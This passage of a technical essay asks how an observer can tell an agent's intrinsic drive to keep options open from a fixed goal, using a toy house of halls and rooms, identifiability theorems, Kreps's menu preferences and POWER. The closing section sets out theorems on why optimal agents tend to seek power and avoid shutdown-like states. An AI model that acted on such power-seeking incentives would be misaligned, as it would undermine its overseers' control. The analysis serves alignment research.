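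Decision theorists have a similar problem. They usually hold that rational preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. The philosopher John Broome discusses an apparent counterexample in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A man named Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly.

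The circle disappears if staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on what Maurice turned down. He then has a consistent ranking. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome comes first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Broome worries that if outcomes may always be split by the available alternatives, no set of choices can violate transitivity, and the requirement is empty. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines several attempts to save the requirements of rationality in this way and discusses the same worry.

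In the house, the corresponding trick is to split room A into "A, with B and C also available" and "A, with nothing else available". An agent that always ends up in A but strictly prefers to go there through H then has the ordinary-looking goal of being in A by choice.

Broome's solution is to restrict the splitting, so that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a reason to dislike staying at home, Maurice may split that outcome. He could not split it by day of the week if nothing depended on the day.

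Applying Broome's test to the house means asking whether it is rational to care about having had alternatives. Many people would say it is, because choosing a dish from a menu is different from getting the only dish in the kitchen. On that view, being in A by choice is a legitimate outcome, and valuing options for their own sake becomes a goal. On the opposite view, the agent's preference is unreasonable, but the agent may still have it. Broome wanted to know what rationality requires, but an observer who wants to explain an agent's behaviour can't rule out a motive because it is unreasonable.

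Some philosophers reject the restriction. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, against Broome's argument. It starts from the point that in standard decision theory, the representation of a decision problem is assumed to include everything relevant already. An observer can follow that practice by fixing the list of states before watching the agent and not adding to it afterwards to save a hypothesis.

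Even with a generous list of goals, an observer can still learn something from the agent's choices. The table with 294 entries can assign different rewards to the seven combinations of rooms that a hall might open onto. For an empowerment drive, a hall that opens only onto A is worth the same as one that opens only onto B or only onto C. For an agent that wants room B within reach, the four combinations that include B are valuable and the other three are not. Both are goals in the rich vocabulary, but they predict different choices. The observer can therefore ask whether the agent's reward depends on the number of exits or on where they lead, instead of asking whether the agent has a drive or a goal.

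### Mirrors and echoes

The behaviour we would predict from an agent that values empowerment also depends on whether we measure its influence over its own observations, as the original papers do, or over the states of the world.

Jacob Cannell, who has argued that empowerment underlies most human drives, gives two cases in which the choice matters. In a three-dimensional world, an agent that maximised its influence over its own observations would be drawn to a mirror, because every movement of its body changes what it sees. In a text-only world, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would give it even more influence over what it observes. A message of ten letters from an alphabet of 26 can take 26¹⁰ forms, so echoing it gives the agent 47 bits of empowerment, though nothing has changed beyond the screen. Cannell proposes measuring the capacity from actions to states instead.

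Hanging a mirror in hall K can reverse the agent's choice in the house. Suppose the agent can wait in a hall and make any of eight gestures there, but can see them only in a mirror. From K it can bring about nine observations, room A and eight reflections, so its empowerment is log₂9 ≈ 3.17 bits. From H, which has no mirror, it can bring about only four, the three rooms and an unchanged view of the hall, so its empowerment is 2 bits. An agent that values influence over observations will therefore go to K.

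If the agent values influence over states, it will go to H. If its posture is part of the state, it can reach eleven states from H (three rooms and eight postures) and nine from K, so H has 3.46 bits and K still has 3.17. If its posture is not part of the state, H has 2 bits and K has 1. The mirror makes no difference in either case.

Measuring empowerment over states still depends on how the designer describes the world. The text on a screen is part of the physical world, so the echo command stays attractive unless the designer leaves the screen out of the state. Measuring over states also counts control that the agent can't perceive. In the experiments with a box on a grid, an agent that could push the box but not see it had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. A measure based on states would have counted the positions of the box.

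Salge and colleagues describe how empowerment can fail to guide an agent that observes too much. If an agent perceives a complete record of its past actions, every sequence of actions produces a different observation, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, wherever it is. In the house, suppose the agent can move left, right or straight ahead in each hall, and all three moves lead from hall K to room A. With a record of its moves, the agent has log₂3 bits of empowerment in both halls, so empowerment gives it no reason to prefer either one. Salge and colleagues call this kind of problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world to guide them.

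Other measures of keeping options open lead to different behaviour. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for taking varied paths through actions and states. On this principle, living things seek food and safety so that they can go on exploring, rather than exploring to find rewards. The reward depends on the variety of what the agent actually does, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do. An occupancy agent would therefore sometimes enter hall K for variety. In the original house, with γ = 0.9 and walking through doors as the only move, it would enter H about 73 per cent of the time and K about 27 per cent. Entering K would therefore not count against this motive, although it does count against an empowerment drive.

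### The lock-pick set

So far the agent has known what its house is like, or at least has had a definite model of it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might resemble the brain, doubts that a creature in a more complicated world could work out what empowers it. His example is someone deciding in the morning whether to put a lock-pick set in their pocket. The set might help if they get locked out, but it also weighs something, takes up space, and would look suspicious if a police officer searched them. Carrying it may be empowering on balance in a city, but probably isn't on a remote mountain. Byrnes concludes that one can't work out what is empowering from one's immediate surroundings alone, because it depends on where one will be later. An adult can make a reasonable guess about that, but a newborn can't.

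Suppose the lock-pick set raises the number of places one can reach in the city from four to eight, but its weight lowers the number on the mountain from eight to four. The set then adds one bit in the city and takes away one on the mountain. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of being in the city gains 0.8 bits on average by carrying it, and someone with a 20 per cent chance loses 0.6.

Byrnes's example bears on one of the original claims for empowerment, that an agent can compute it from local knowledge. There is some evidence for this claim in simple worlds. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that squares with higher five-step empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to all the other squares, so an agent could learn something about the whole maze by looking five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues add that this can't hold in general, since the world may be quite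 different just beyond the agent's horizon. In the box world, the relationship no longer held when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. The morning with the lock-pick set is another case of this kind.

Cannell replies that an agent always estimates empowerment from what it currently knows, so the estimates don't require omniscience. A newborn's estimates would concern things like controlling its limbs, not lock picks. This answers the objection that an empowerment drive would be impossible to follow, but it adopts the believed reading. To predict whether someone will take the lock-pick set, an observer now needs to know where that person expects to be.

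That expectation usually depends on what the person wants to do. Cannell lists goals and plans among the things that affect an option's value. Even if two people care only about having options during the day, the one who plans to climb a mountain will leave the set at home, while the one with an errand in town may take it. The two explanations are then hard to separate even in principle, because the agent's goals are an input to calculating its empowerment.

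### An intrinsic drive in the equations of universal AI

Another way to connect drives and goals is to identify one term in an agent's objective as empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) do this for an idealised agent in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, and conclude that such agents seek power both as a means to reward and as a direct consequence of an intrinsic drive.

Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by the evidence, and plans for the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan, and proved that it converges to AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi give each action a the following score:

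score(a) = Q(a) − λ ln[π\*(a) / ζ(a)]

Here Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, ζ(a) is the agent's predicted probability of taking that action, π\*(a) is the probability that the optimal policy would take it, and λ sets the weight of the last term. The average of the logarithm over the optimal policy's actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

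Hayashi and Takahashi present this as a reinterpretation of a term that Self-AIXI already has. But they also say that setting λ to zero gives back the original objective, so the term is an addition. The appendix gives λ as positive in one place and negative in another. The term is supposed to push the agent towards the optimal policy, which would require a negative λ, because a positive λ lowers the score of actions that the optimal policy favours more than the agent's predictions do.

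The link to empowerment comes from a method of approximation. Channel capacity is hard to compute, so researchers often train a model to guess which actions led to an outcome, and use its guesses to estimate the capacity. The result is called variational empowerment. In simplified form, Hayashi and Takahashi write

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between π\* and ζ

As the agent learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. On this argument, the agent maximises variational empowerment as it improves.

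But reducing the divergence only makes the estimate more accurate, and doesn't increase the empowerment being estimated. Suppose an agent in the house wants room A and slightly prefers hall K, so its optimal policy is to go through K. At first it predicts that it will enter K half the time, and the divergence at the entrance is one bit. Later it predicts K with a probability of 0.99, and the divergence falls to 0.014 bits. By the equation, the agent has nearly maximised variational empowerment, yet it is walking into a hall with one exit, where its empowerment is zero.

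It is doubtful that the two quantities are the same. Empowerment depends on how well the agent's actions can be inferred from the outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probability that the policy would choose those actions, which is a different quantity. They also define the outcome as the agent's history, which includes its actions. The actions can then always be inferred perfectly, so empowerment is equally high everywhere, as it was for the agent with a record of its own moves.

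They also offer an argument that doesn't rely on the equations. Suppose an agent can enter a region where it has a lot of control or one where it has little, with the same short-term reward in both. They suggest that an agent that cared only about reward might be indifferent, while one that sought empowerment would prefer more control. The reward-seeking agent would be indifferent if it considered only short-term reward. But AIXI plans ahead, and so does the agent that wants room B, which strictly prefers H although neither hall gives it any reward on the first step.

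The paper reports no experiments, and its results assume unlimited computing power and an agent that gives the true environment some probability from the start. Under those assumptions, Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the extra term does not harm the agent's long-run performance, since the agent still converges to AIXI. This result is useful for anyone who wants to add an incentive to explore, but it also undercuts the claim about motives. If the term vanishes as the agent learns, the fully trained agent earns as much reward as one that never had the term, and an observer would need other evidence to say that it seeks power for its own sake.

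## Changing the environment to separate a drive from a fixed goal

Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one house can lead to different behaviour after a builder moves the doors. Suppose an observer has seen an agent enter hall H in the original house. The agent might want B, want C, like H itself, or value empowerment. The builder now makes K open onto A and B, and H onto C. An agent that wants B or values empowerment will go to K, while one that wants C or likes H will go to H. If the agent goes to K, the builder can distinguish between the two remaining explanations by making K open onto B alone and H onto A and C. An agent that wants B will still go to K, but one that values empowerment will go to H.

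Each new environment can only reduce the number of possible explanations, because a reward function has to fit the agent's behaviour in every environment. How many explanations remain depends on how freely the observer can choose the environments and how the agent makes its choices.

### How many environments identify a fixed reward

Amin and Singh first consider an observer who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of places and sees the agent's complete optimal policy under each one. They assume that the reward depends only on the place and stays the same in every environment. If rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst place to 1 for the best, the observer can find the reward of each of d places to within ε, using a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε).

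The observer first divides the places into pairs. From either place in a pair, the agent can stay or move to the other, and its choice shows that it likes the chosen place at least as much as the other. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best place. The observer finds the worst place in the same way.

The observer then turns the best and worst places into dead ends. In every other place, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble that leads to the best place with some probability and to the worst place otherwise. Suppose room C is worth 0.3 to the agent. It will accept a 50 per cent chance of the best place, refuse a 25 per cent chance and accept a 37.5 per cent chance. After these three experiments, the observer knows C is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. With 1,024 places and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes at most 27 experiments: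 ten to find the best place, ten to find the worst and seven rounds of gambles.

Most observers can't redesign the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only choose from a given set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to square y instead of the more rewarding square x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If γ is 0.9 and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times as much as x. Amin and Singh suggest always choosing the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and prove that this needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by at most a logarithmic factor.

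Two environments can be enough if the agent makes informative mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the maximal causal entropy agent, whose bonus for acting unpredictably is λ times the entropy of its choice of action. For a single environment, they prove that an observer can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the agent's policy π:

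f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

With n states, this leaves n numbers undetermined. A second environment gives a second formula for the same f. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action, with 2n unknowns in total. If the environments differ enough to meet Cao and colleagues' definition of "value-distinguishing", either the equations determine the reward up to an added constant or no reward function fits both policies. The observer also learns the scale of the rewards, because λ is known and the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward.

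Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this condition in a form that is easy to check. They arrange the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent landed on a random neighbouring square instead of the one it was heading for.

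Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to any number of experts. They also show that no number is enough when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent may enjoy sunny days, but if it can't affect the weather, the enjoyment will never influence its choices.

| Result | Environments needed | What the reward may depend on | How the agent chooses | What remains unknown |
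|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | about log(d/ε), freely chosen | the state | without mistakes | unit and zero point |
| Cao and colleagues | two that differ enough | the state and action | reward plus entropy | zero point |
| Rolland and colleagues | two or more that pass the rank test | the state and action | reward plus entropy | zero point |

### What happens if the reward depends on the doors

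All three results assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment. An empowerment drive violates this assumption, because entering hall H is worth 1 bit when the hall opens onto two rooms and 0 bits when it opens onto one.

An observer who used Amin and Singh's procedure on an empowerment agent might not notice that it has a drive rather than a fixed goal, because the result looks ordinary. When the agent can either stay in a place or move to the place paired with it, every place has one bit of empowerment, so the agent is indifferent and the choice of a "best" and a "worst" place is arbitrary. The agent then refuses every gamble, since both prizes are dead ends. The procedure therefore gives the supposedly worst place a reward of 0 and every other place a reward of 1. These rewards reflect the layouts used in the experiments and don't predict what the agent will do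 in a house.

Cao and colleagues' theorem is more useful here because it allows for the possibility that no reward function fits. An observer can therefore use a method for finding an agent's reward to test whether the agent has a fixed reward at all. If no fixed reward can explain what the agent does in several environments, the observer has refuted the hypothesis that it has a fixed goal.

This test can wrongly rule out a fixed goal if it allows too few kinds of reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it steps through a door into the garden. If the builder redirects the door to the cellar, using it earns 0. A reward written as a function of state and action alone has then changed, even though the agent's goal is the same. To rule out a fixed goal convincingly, the test should therefore also cover rewards that depend on where an action leads.

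### Four layouts that no fixed reward fits

A house with two halls and two rooms is enough for such a refutation. The builder arranges the doors in four ways, and the agent always knows the current arrangement. As before, it can't turn back, and it stays in the room it enters.

| Layout | Rooms off H | Rooms off K | Empowerment agent | Agent that wants only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A | H | H |
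| 2 | A, B | B | H | either |
| 3 | A | A, B | K | K |
| 4 | B | A, B | K | either |

The hall with two rooms has one bit of empowerment and the other has none, so an empowerment agent strictly prefers the fuller hall each time. To see whether a fixed reward could produce the same four preferences, write HA for the total discounted reward of going through H to A and staying there, and define HB, KA and KB in the same way. These totals can include rewards for halls, rooms, doors or particular steps. Because the reward function is fixed, each route has the same value in every layout where it is available. The four preferences then require:

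- Layout 1: max(HA, HB) > KA
- Layout 2: max(HA, HB) > KB
- Layout 3: max(KA, KB) > HA
- Layout 4: max(KA, KB) > HB

In layouts 1 and 2, the better route through H beats both routes through K, so a full H must be worth more than a full K. In layouts 3 and 4, the better route through K beats both routes through H, which requires the opposite. Therefore, no fixed reward on states or transitions fits all four choices.

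Another way to see this is that an agent with a fixed reward has a favourite among the four routes. If its favourite is to go through H to B, layout 4 leaves that route open and gives K the second room. The agent will still take its favourite route, or another that it likes equally well, so it can't strictly prefer K. The same argument works for each of the other routes, using one of the other layouts.

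The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, as long as it is the same in all four layouts. The observer also doesn't need to identify the agent's reward. These layouts don't make that possible, because the matrix of Rolland and colleagues has rank 16 and identifying the reward would require rank 19. For instance, the observer can't tell a reward for entering a hall from a larger one for leaving it a step later. Such differences don't affect the argument, which only compares whole routes.

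All four layouts are necessary if the observer sees only which hall the agent prefers. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for entering B and 0.1 for entering H prefers the fuller hall in layouts 1, 2 and 3, so only layout 4 distinguishes it from an agent that values options for their own sake. Whichever layout the observer leaves out, a similar agent prefers the fuller hall in the other three.

Two layouts are enough if the observer considers only goals about the rooms. Preferring H in layout 1 then means that B is worth more than A, and preferring H in layout 2 means the opposite. Layouts 1 and 3 are also enough, even for rewards attached to halls, if the observer can see that the agent is indifferent between A and B once it is inside a full hall. Both routes through H are then equally good, and so are both routes through K, so an agent with a fixed goal can't prefer H in layout 1 and K in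 layout 3. Moving a door therefore lets the observer distinguish an empowerment drive from a liking for H, which was impossible in the earlier house even for an observer who knew all the agent's ties.

### Strict preferences and imperfect choices

The refutation requires strict preferences. An agent that only wants room B never has a reason to avoid the fuller hall, so if it always breaks ties in favour of that hall, it will behave exactly like an empowerment agent. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it has a one in four chance of choosing the fuller hall in all four layouts. The chance of this happening in five runs through the layouts is 1 in 1,024, so repeated trials can rule out lucky coin tosses but not a habit of breaking ties in favour of the hall with more doors.

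A small penalty for entering the fuller hall also deals with the habit. Suppose the agent is known to dislike the penalty as much as a loss of t. If it still goes to the fuller hall in every layout, a full H must be worth at least t more than a full K, and a full K at least t more than a full H. Both can't be true, even if some of the choices were ties. An empowerment agent will accept any penalty equivalent to a loss of less than one bit.

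Real agents also make mistakes, which a Boltzmann-rational model allows for. A Boltzmann-rational empowerment agent with β = 1 enters the fuller hall 73 per cent of the time in every layout. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed reward can't choose the fuller hall more than half the time in all four layouts. It more often chooses the hall its reward favours, so its reward would have to favour the fuller hall in every layout, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

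However, an agent whose goal changes between runs can produce very similar figures. Suppose that on each run it wants A or B with equal probability, knows which before it sets out, and tosses a coin if both halls lead to that room. It then enters the fuller hall 75 per cent of the time in every layout, even though it has an ordinary goal on each run.

The observer can separate these two agents by watching which rooms they enter. In layout 1, an agent with changing wishes goes to K only when it wants A, so when it enters H it more often wants B. From H, it goes to B two times in three, while the empowerment agent chooses each room half the time. If an agent enters the fuller hall every time, its hall choices alone are enough to separate the two, because an agent with changing wishes would enter the fuller hall on all of 20 choices only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

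Agents that maximise reward plus entropy, like those studied by Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, pose a different problem. If walking through a door is the only possible action, a hall with two doors allows more unpredictable behaviour than a hall with one. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent of this kind that receives no reward anywhere enters the hall with two doors 65 per cent of the time in every layout. It seems to value options even though they bring it no reward. This isn't an empowerment drive, though one could call it a drive for variety.

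Giving each single door two handles separates an empowerment drive from a fixed reward. The agent then has two actions in every hall, so an entropy-maximising agent with no rewards becomes indifferent between the halls. The extra handle doesn't increase empowerment, because both handles lead to the same room. No fixed reward on states and actions can now make an entropy-maximising agent favour the fuller hall in all four layouts.

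The test also requires the observer to use the same list of states as the hypothesis. If "H with two doors" and "H with one door" count as different states, a fixed reward can easily fit all four choices. The agent must know what it wants before it chooses a hall, because an agent that expects to find out later has an ordinary reason to keep both rooms available.

### Why a reward that fits one house may fail in the next

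Skalse and Abate prove four theorems that seem to undermine any comparison between environments. Suppose an observer infers a reward function from an agent's complete policy under one set of dynamics. Theorem 52 shows that if the dynamics change, even in a single state, the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one. Theorem 54 shows the same for a change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect what happens. Both theorems cover all three kinds of agent Skalse and Abate studied.

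Skalse and Abate also prove that the error can reach its maximum (Theorems 53 and 55). They measure how differently two reward functions rank the available policies, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. Reward functions that fit the observed policy can be as much as 1 apart in the new environment, whatever that policy is and however small the change to the environment.

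They illustrate the effect of new dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right ends up directly right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for ending up anywhere to the right and −1 for anywhere to the left. Another gives −1 for going directly right and 2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both functions, and the averages for the other moves also match. But if the grid stops being slippery, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

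A tiny change in dynamics can have the same effect as the large one in the slippery grid if some rewards are huge. In the original house, the step from K into B is impossible, so a reward of 10,000 for it would not affect what an agent that wanted B did. If K's door instead leads to B one time in a thousand, the same reward adds 10 on average to the value of using the door, and the agent goes to K.

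The discount factor can matter just as much. Suppose the agent gets 900 extra for entering H and loses 1,000 on leaving it. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss cancels the gain, and an agent that wants B goes through H as before. At γ = 0.91, the discounted loss exceeds the gain by 10, so the agent avoids H.

These theorems don't contradict the four-layout test, because they concern predicting behaviour in one environment from behaviour in another. In the test, the observer watches the agent in all four layouts and asks whether any single reward function fits all its behaviour. The proof covers every possible reward function, including those with very large rewards in unexpected places. The theorems also help explain why moving the doors is so informative, because if two reward functions fit the old behaviour but predict opposite behaviour in the new house, watching the agent there can rule out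 one of them.

Rolland and colleagues' results are compatible with the theorems for similar reasons. The researchers use several environments and assume that the reward for an action doesn't depend on its result. In one experiment, wind blew agents off course as they moved around a grid. Observing four agents under different winds was enough to work out the optimal behaviour under other winds, but not to identify the reward.

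The theorems suggest that the four-layout test can go wrong if the observer is slightly mistaken about the dynamics. Suppose a hall's only door sticks one time in a thousand and keeps the agent in the hall for another step, while the doors of a full hall never stick. An agent with a fixed penalty of 10,000 for getting stuck will strictly prefer the fuller hall in all four layouts. An observer who believes that no door ever sticks would conclude that the agent has no fixed goal, when in fact its goal is to avoid getting stuck.

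The toll for entering the fuller hall limits this kind of mistake. The penalty for getting stuck would explain why the agent accepts the toll only if the penalty were about a thousand times as large. The observer can also make the doors more reliable, raise the toll, or decide in advance that such a large penalty relative to the toll is too unlikely to consider. Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this last kind, such as considering only simple reward functions, as a way to get better guarantees than the worst case allows.

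## Agents that do not yet know what they will want

The four-layout test assumes that the agent knows which room it wants before it chooses a hall. People often have to choose before they know what they will want. Someone who books a restaurant months ahead may not know whether they will feel like salad or steak, so they have a reason to pick a place that serves both. Economists call the outcomes that remain open after such a choice a menu. An agent that is unsure what it will want still has an ordinary goal, but it learns the details of that goal only after it has chosen its menu.

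Suppose an agent in the house will want either room A or room B, with equal probability. It finds out which once it is inside a hall, and it gets a reward of 1 for entering the room it wants. The menus are then worth:

value of {A, B} = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

value of {A} = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

value of {B} = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

Discounting would multiply all three by the same factor. The agent strictly prefers having both rooms available to having either one alone, and would give up anything worth less than half the prize to keep both, even though its reward comes only from entering a room.

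This agent strictly prefers the fuller hall in all four layouts. An empowerment agent does too, but an agent with a fixed goal can't. This agent learns what it wants before it picks a room, so the fuller hall's value to it is the average value of the best room for each goal it might have. That average is 1, whereas a room picked in advance is worth only ½.

The odds don't have to be even for this to work. If the agent will want A nine times in ten, {A, B} is still worth 1, while {A} is worth 0.9 and {B} 0.1. An observer could detect the uneven odds by offering a choice between A alone and B alone, since an empowerment agent would be indifferent between them. But indifference between single rooms only rules out uneven odds, and the agent could still be uncertain about what it will want.

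### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps worked out which preferences over menus an agent with uncertain wants can have. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a finite set of outcomes and preferences that satisfy three axioms:

1. The agent can compare any two menus, and its comparisons are transitive.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains.
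3. If adding certain outcomes to a menu makes no difference, then adding them to any larger menu that contains the first one makes no difference either.

The third axiom is the least obvious. If adding B to the menu {A} makes no difference to the agent, then A must be at least as good as B in every future the agent considers possible. Adding B to {A, C} can't help either, since the agent would never need B while A was available.

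Kreps's theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some list of possible future tastes produces the same ranking by the formula

V(x) = sum over s of [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

Here x is a menu, s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the value of outcome b to an agent with that taste. The formula adds up the values of the best outcome on the menu for each taste. Dividing this sum by the number of tastes gives the average value if every taste is equally likely.

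Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini pointed out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) that ranking menus by size satisfies all three axioms. Sizes are numbers, so the agent can compare any two menus and its comparisons are transitive. A menu is never smaller than one it contains. And if adding some outcomes doesn't make a menu larger, they were already on it, so they are also on any menu that contains it and can't make that menu larger either.

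An empowerment agent ranks menus of reliable exits by size, because its empowerment with N exits is log₂N, which rises with N. An agent that is equally likely to want each of three rooms ranks them the same way, because menus of one, two and three rooms are worth ⅓, ⅔ and 1 to it. Choices between such menus therefore cannot show whether an agent has an empowerment drive or does not yet know what it will want.

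Other drives for options are easier to detect. Suppose an agent values being anywhere with at least three exits but otherwise doesn't care how many there are. Adding B to {A} makes no difference to it, but adding B to {A, C} does, because that brings the number of exits to three. This violates the third axiom, so no list of future tastes can explain the agent's choices.

An agent that strictly prefers {A} to {A, B} violates the second axiom. Dekel and colleagues drop this axiom for most of their analysis because an agent may want to remove a temptation, commit itself for strategic reasons, or avoid the trouble of choosing from a long menu. A dieter, for instance, may prefer a restaurant with no cake. A strict preference for the smaller menu counts against both the uncertainty about future wants that Kreps describes and an empowerment drive.

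The theorem describes an agent's choices, and the agent need not have in mind the list of tastes that fits them. Dekel and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the agent foresees the tastes in the formula. An agent that simply counts its options will therefore act as if it were unsure what it will want.

### What lotteries reveal about future tastes

More than one list of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with two lists that both rank menus of three outcomes by size. On one list, the agent will have a single favourite and rank the other two equally. On the other, it will never have ties. With rooms as the outcomes, the following values fit their example:

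| Future taste | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single favourite: A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Single favourite: B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Single favourite: C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No ties: A, then C, then B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No ties: B, then A, then C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No ties: C, then B, then A | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the single-favourite tastes, menus of one, two and three rooms are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the tastes that have no ties, they are worth 3, 5 and 6.

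Dekel and colleagues get around this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers A for certain or an even chance of B or C, and the builder adds a third item, an even chance of A or B. An agent with a single favourite never needs the new item, so the menu is worth 5 with or without it. If the agent's tastes have no ties, the new item is the best one available when the agent ranks B first, A second and C last, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5.

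If each possible future taste satisfies expected utility, meaning that the agent values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, then the agent's choices among menus of lotteries determine the list of tastes essentially uniquely. An observer can then learn much more about what an agent with uncertain wants might come to want. The theorem still assumes that uncertain wants are the right explanation for the choices.

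They add an independence axiom to get a formula that, like Kreps's, adds up over tastes. If the agent prefers menu x to menu y, it must also prefer a mixture of x with any third menu to the same mixture of y with that menu. *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) corrected the original theorem's continuity assumptions. In the corrected version, an additive formula with positive weights exists if and only if the agent's preferences are consistent, are continuous in the usual sense of expected-utility theory, never count additional items as a drawback, and satisfy the independence axiom. Value is then linear in mixtures, so a 40 per cent chance of one menu and a 60 per cent chance of another is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

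The 2001 assumptions about lotteries do not help an observer who can offer only menus without lotteries. Gorno (2016) shows in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* that they place no additional restrictions on choices between such menus.

Even with lotteries, choices between menus don't reveal how likely each taste is. A 50 per cent chance of wanting B, with a prize of 1 for getting it, adds as much to a menu's value as a 25 per cent chance with a prize of 2. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that this prevents standard representations from separating tastes from beliefs, and proposes letting the choice of menu depend on events that the observer can also see. Another solution is to record what the agent later picks from its menu. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show that choices of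 menus and choices from them together identify the probabilities and strengths of the tastes, provided the agent correctly anticipates its later choices.

### POWER

POWER, the measure that came up under instrumental convergence, has nearly the same form as Kreps's formula. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. POWER is the average value that an agent could obtain from a state if it acted optimally, where the average runs over a distribution of possible reward functions:

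POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and cannot change that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step. If every state gave a reward of 1, the bracket would be γ/(1 − γ) and POWER would be 1.

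We can calculate POWER in the original house by supposing that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a hall moves to the best room available and stays there, so the hall's POWER is the expected highest reward among its rooms. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. Hall H therefore has a POWER of ¾, and hall K has ½. A room also has ½, because an agent there must stay and the room's average reward is ½. Empowerment ranks these states in the same order.

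POWER and Kreps's V both take the best available outcome under each possible want and then average over wants. The main difference is that POWER covers rewards over time, so the items on the menu are whole courses of action. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to choices over time, using formulas in which a menu's value includes the value of the later menus it leads to.

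The average can describe two different situations. Turner and colleagues mostly use it to describe an observer who doesn't know which reward function the agent has, while the agent knows its own goal and acts on it. In Kreps's case, the agent itself doesn't know what it will want. Of the two agents, only the uncertain one can prefer the fuller hall in all four layouts, so an observer could easily tell them apart by their behaviour even though the same formula describes both.

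### What the power-seeking theorems show

Turner and colleagues proved theorems about how many goals favour keeping options open. For any reward function, they considered every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Under certain symmetry conditions, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the action that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer.

The house meets the conditions. The reward function that gives 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere has six versions, one for each state where the 1 could be. An agent strictly prefers hall H in three of them (with the 1 in H, B or C), strictly prefers K in one (with the 1 in K), and is indifferent in the other two (with the 1 at the entrance or in A). A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It implies that they tend to avoid a state they can never leave when there are several others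 where they could settle. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent does best by staying alive under most reward functions, because death leads to a single "game over" state and survival to many possible endings.

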